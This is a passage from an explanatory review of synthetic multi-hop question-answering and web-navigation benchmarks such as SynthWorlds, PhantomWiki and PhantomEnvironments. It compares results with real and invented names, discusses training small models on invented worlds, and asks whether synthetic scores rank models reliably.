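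| Model | Names | No documents | One search | Repeated search | Right pages supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Real | 21.6 | 49.8 | 54.3 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | Invented | 0.2 | 24.4 | 38.1 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Real | 19.4 | 37.3 | 46.8 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Invented | 0.6 | 17.2 | 38.3 | 80.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Real | 21.6 | 43.5 | 38.3 | 73.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Invented | 1.8 | 22.1 | 23.6 | 82.8 |
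| gpt-oss-20b | Real | 17.1 | 41.0 | 30.7 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Invented | 1.6 | 20.2 | 18.4 | 76.7 |

Without documents, the gap is 15 to 21 points, and the scores near zero confirm that models can't answer the invented questions from memory. A single search raises every score but doesn't close the gap, which grows to between 20 and 25 points. Repeated search narrows it to between 8 and 16 points. (With real names, both gpt-oss models did worse with repeated search than with one search, which the researchers attribute to trouble following its prompt format.)

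When the models had the right pages, the gap reversed and all four did better with invented names, so unfamiliar names didn't stop them from combining facts. They seem to have done worse with invented names in the search conditions largely because the pages were harder to find. For GPT-5-mini, one search found 56% of the needed pages with real names and 45% with invented ones. A model can also make up for a missing page if it remembers the fact, which is only possible with real names.

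The researchers attribute the reversal to memorized facts distracting models from the text. An incomplete answer key may also contribute. One question leads to William I of Germany and asks which conflict he took part in. The expected answer is the Napoleonic Wars, so a model that answered with the Franco-Prussian War, in which he also took part, would be marked wrong. A model reading the invented version has no outside knowledge that could supply a second answer. One researcher checked 30 question pairs and judged them all unambiguous, but so small a sample can't rule out faults in up to about 10% of the full set.

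In the second task, an agent had up to 30 steps to get from one page to another by clicking links. The shortest route usually took about five. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target in 50.8% of cases with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. When it could also read the pages, its success rate barely changed with real names (52.3%) but rose to 30.6% with invented ones. Across six models, access to the page text reduced the gap between real and invented names from 15–31 percentage points to 9–22.

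The agents' written reasoning suggests why the gap persists. One agent looking for the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When GPT-5-mini was given real names and only links, 48% of its steps mentioned at least one entity it hadn't yet encountered.

#### What the pairing isolates

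The real-name and invented-world versions have the same graph, sentences and questions, so a difference in scores can't come from longer chains or harder prose. A model may score low on the invented version because the reasoning is too hard or because it lacks knowledge it normally relies on. Comparing the two scores helps to distinguish these causes.

However, the pairing removes background knowledge about languages and continents as well as biographical facts, since English becomes "Velthar" and Asia becomes "Nystoria". The search programs may also work less well with unfamiliar names, so the gap may reflect the whole system and not just the language model.

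The pairing also doesn't measure the effect of messy documents, because the pages with real names are as clean and machine-written as the others. An experiment to measure that effect would keep the names fixed and vary the text, for example by having people rewrite some of the pages, leaving out a fact, or adding a record that contradicts a stated fact.

### Training on invented facts and testing on real ones

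If practice on invented families makes a model better at questions about real documents, the two tasks probably have some skill in common. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* tested this with four small models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each training run used 10,000 examples from one of four generators:

- PhantomWiki, with worlds of 25 people
- a family-tree generator that asks how two people are related
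- GSM-∞, which produces arithmetic word problems
- puzzles about which characters are lying

The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning. A model attempted each question several times, and training made the attempts with correct final answers more likely. Intermediate steps earned no reward. The models then answered 500 questions from each of five natural-language collections, including HotpotQA, MuSiQue and the real-name half of SynthWorlds. Each prompt contained the necessary documents and distractors.

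Scores rose on all five collections. After training on PhantomWiki, the F1 of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose by between 56% and 131%. These gains are relative to low starting scores, such as 0.36 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MuSiQue.

Some of the gains came from learning to format an answer. As a control, the researchers trained each model with a reward only for putting its answer inside the required tags. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on *HotpotQA* from 0.02 to 0.43, so its results are weak evidence about reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B's score hardly changed, so its gains from PhantomWiki are better evidence that its reasoning improved.

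What the models learned is less clear. Training on arithmetic problems and puzzles about liars also helped, although neither involves following family relations. These tasks may all teach a general skill, such as keeping track of intermediate results or working through a long prompt carefully. On two datasets that list the answer to each step, trained models mentioned the correct intermediate answers more often. This is consistent with the models getting better at following chains, but a model that writes more will also mention more names.

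Two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved less consistently. Their size may not be the cause, because they started from higher scores and the researchers trained them with fewer attempts per question because memory was limited. Training on real questions worked better than training on invented ones, especially when the training and test questions came from the same collection.

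#### PhantomEnvironments: agents that search

In those experiments, the models were given all the documents. In PhantomEnvironments, Kabra and colleagues also trained models to find the documents. They put articles about 1,000 fictional people into a search index and generated about 55,000 questions with chains of up to seven relations. The model received only the question, and each search returned three articles.

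For comparison, the same models were trained on 55,000 real questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to search. The table gives F1 scores in percent for two of the four models, from one of two training runs. FRAMES is a set of real questions that can require up to 15 hops through Wikipedia.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | Trained on invented world | Trained on real questions | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | Trained on invented world | Trained on real questions |
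|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 | 61.5 | 65.9 | 44.2 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMQA | 30.3 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | 21.9 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 17.7 | 35.9 | 37.6 | 23.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 9.9 | 34.8 | 25.1 | 15.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES | 12.6 | 27.6 | 21.3 | 16.2 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

Training on the invented world greatly improved both models on all six tests. Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini also improved on all six. As in the earlier project, some of the improvement may come from learning the format, which here includes how to call the search tool.

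Kabra and colleagues conclude that real training data works better on the three older tests and that the invented world works better on the newer ones, at least for the Qwen models. On the real-name version of SynthWorlds, one of the newer tests, the models trained on real questions did slightly better, although the differences are small enough to be chance. The models trained on the invented world did better on the invented-name version, which isn't surprising, since their training also used unfamiliar people. FRAMES is the strongest evidence for training on the invented world, because its questions are real and the models trained on fiction still did better. For Llama and Phi, training on real questions still worked better on the newer tests overall.

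Training on fiction cut the SynthWorlds gap in the smaller Qwen model from about 8 points to almost zero, whereas training on real questions widened it to about 11. But Phi's gap grew from 7.0 to 8.4 points after training on fiction. A smaller gap also doesn't mean a better system, since the Qwen models trained on fiction relied less on familiar names but did no better than the others when the names were real.

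The agents did about as well in a new world of 1,000 people and slightly worse in one of 10,000, so they hadn't simply memorised their training world. A larger and more confusing index that combined the documents from all six tests lowered the trained Qwen2.5-7B's average score only from 48.4 to 46.5, although Llama's fell from 35.1 to 29.9.

Models that had learned the bad habit of pasting whole questions with very specific filters into the search tool also did this with real questions. Asked "What song did Paul McCartney write for the performer of Valotte?", one of them searched for the full question, tried five near-copies of it and gave the wrong song. A model trained on plain chains first looked up the performer, Julian Lennon, and then found "Hey Jude". Training on a flawed synthetic benchmark can therefore make a model worse at answering real questions.

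### Do the scores rank models correctly?

Training on synthetic questions may help a model with real tasks, but that doesn't show that the models with the highest scores on those questions are also the best at real work. To find out whether family-tree scores predict performance on real work, researchers would have to test many models on both and compare the results. There appears to be no published study of this kind for family-tree or company-graph benchmarks.

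The SynthWorlds scores offer limited evidence that the order in which models rank doesn't depend much on whether names are real or invented. When the right pages were supplied, four models ranked in the same order with both kinds of names, except that Gemini 2.0 Flash and gpt-oss-120b swapped places. On the navigation task with page text, six models ranked in the same order except for the top two, whose scores with invented names were only a point apart. But the real-name and invented-name versions share the same questions and prose, so they don't show whether the order would hold for vague questions about messy documents.

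Researchers have made wider comparisons for other kinds of artificial test, with mixed results. *SciCoQA* (2026) tests whether models can spot mismatches between a scientific paper and its code. Across models, the share of planted mismatches found correlated at 0.94 with the share of real ones found. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on machine-written questions and accuracy on human-written ones. The correlation fell to 0.28 when GPT-4.1 mini wrote the questions, apparently because they were too easy.

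Older tests of long prompts were also too easy. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied 59 models and found that "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model retrieves one planted fact from a long text, didn't reliably predict performance on more realistic tasks. Most of the models had perfect scores, so the tests couldn't rank them. Short family puzzles on which the best models now make one or two mistakes in 500 have the same problem. *HELMET*'s more realistic tasks, which included summarising and answering questions about long documents, also correlated weakly with one another, so no single score could predict all of them well.

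A benchmark may also rank systems reliably when they differ in one part but not when they differ in another. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared system rankings from machine-written and human questions on four sets of documents, two of them from a software company. The rankings mostly agreed when the systems differed only in their search settings. When the systems used different language models, the rankings often disagreed, and some were reversed.

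van Elburg and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. GPT-4o wrote the artificial questions and answers, and its style may have favoured some models. Questions made from templates avoid this problem. The other reason applies to them as well, which is that the artificial questions posed a different task. Real users tended to ask broader and sometimes vague questions, and every system scored lower on the human questions. Only four search settings and five language models took part, too few for firm conclusions about either ranking.

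Even a high correlation can mislead, because models that are better in general tend to do better on everything. *SciCoQA* includes this caution about its own result. A *partial correlation* removes the part that a measure of general ability $g$ can explain. If $s$ is the score on an invented benchmark and $w$ is the score on real work, it is

$$r_{sw \cdot g} = \frac{r_{sw} - r_{sg}\,r_{wg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sg}^2)(1 - r_{wg}^2)}}.$$

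Suppose benchmark scores and performance on real tasks correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.90 with general ability. The partial correlation, controlling for general ability, is then (0.80 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05. The benchmark would rank models fairly well but add almost no information beyond a general test. If the first correlation were 0.90 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.47, and the benchmark would be measuring something more specific that matters for those tasks.

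### Practice on a public generator

Newly generated worlds prevent a model from memorising the answers, but it can still practise on the same type of puzzle. It can learn the templates, the usual relations and the shape of the families without having seen the particular family in the test. Anyone can download PhantomWiki's generator, and one of the four generators in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, which asks how two relatives are related, comes from a public library built for training.

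The same project shows how much this can distort a comparison. The researchers trained two models to imitate worked solutions to GSM-∞'s arithmetic problems, then tested them on new problems from the same generator. They also tried reinforcement learning on those problems.

| Model | Training on GSM-∞ | New GSM-∞ problems (% correct) | HotpotQA (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 2.4 | 35.7 |
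| Qwen3-0.6B | Imitation | 77.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 13.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Imitation | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 85.3 | 66.6 |

After imitation training, the smaller model scored 77.4% on new GSM-∞ problems, while the larger model without that training scored 13.5%. The smaller model still scored well below the larger one on *HotpotQA*. The two models trained by imitation tied on GSM-∞ but were 18 points apart on *HotpotQA*. Testing on new GSM-∞ problems did not prevent this mismatch between the benchmarks, because the models had learned the type of problem. GSM-∞ problems are arithmetic, but the effect doesn't seem specific to arithmetic.

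Scores are hard to compare unless developers disclose what they trained their models on. Of two models with the same PhantomWiki score, one may have trained on thousands of similar worlds and the other on none. A score still has some value after such training, since reinforcement learning improved both models on both tests.

Worked examples in the prompt are a milder form of practice. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) uses all 1,200 invented-name questions from SynthWorlds and gives every system worked examples of all six question structures. This makes the comparison fair, but people with real questions rarely supply a worked example of the same form.

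Another weakness of SynthWorlds is that its pages and questions are public. A model could train on them and learn where Yardley Raleth Quor was born, just as it could learn where Robert Silverberg was born. Building a new pair of worlds would prevent this, and the first pair cost only $372 in model fees. A designer can also check whether a model has trained on the form of the questions by publishing one set of templates and keeping another private, with different wording and different combinations of relations. If models without such training score equally well on both sets, a model that scores much higher on the public set has probably trained on similar questions.
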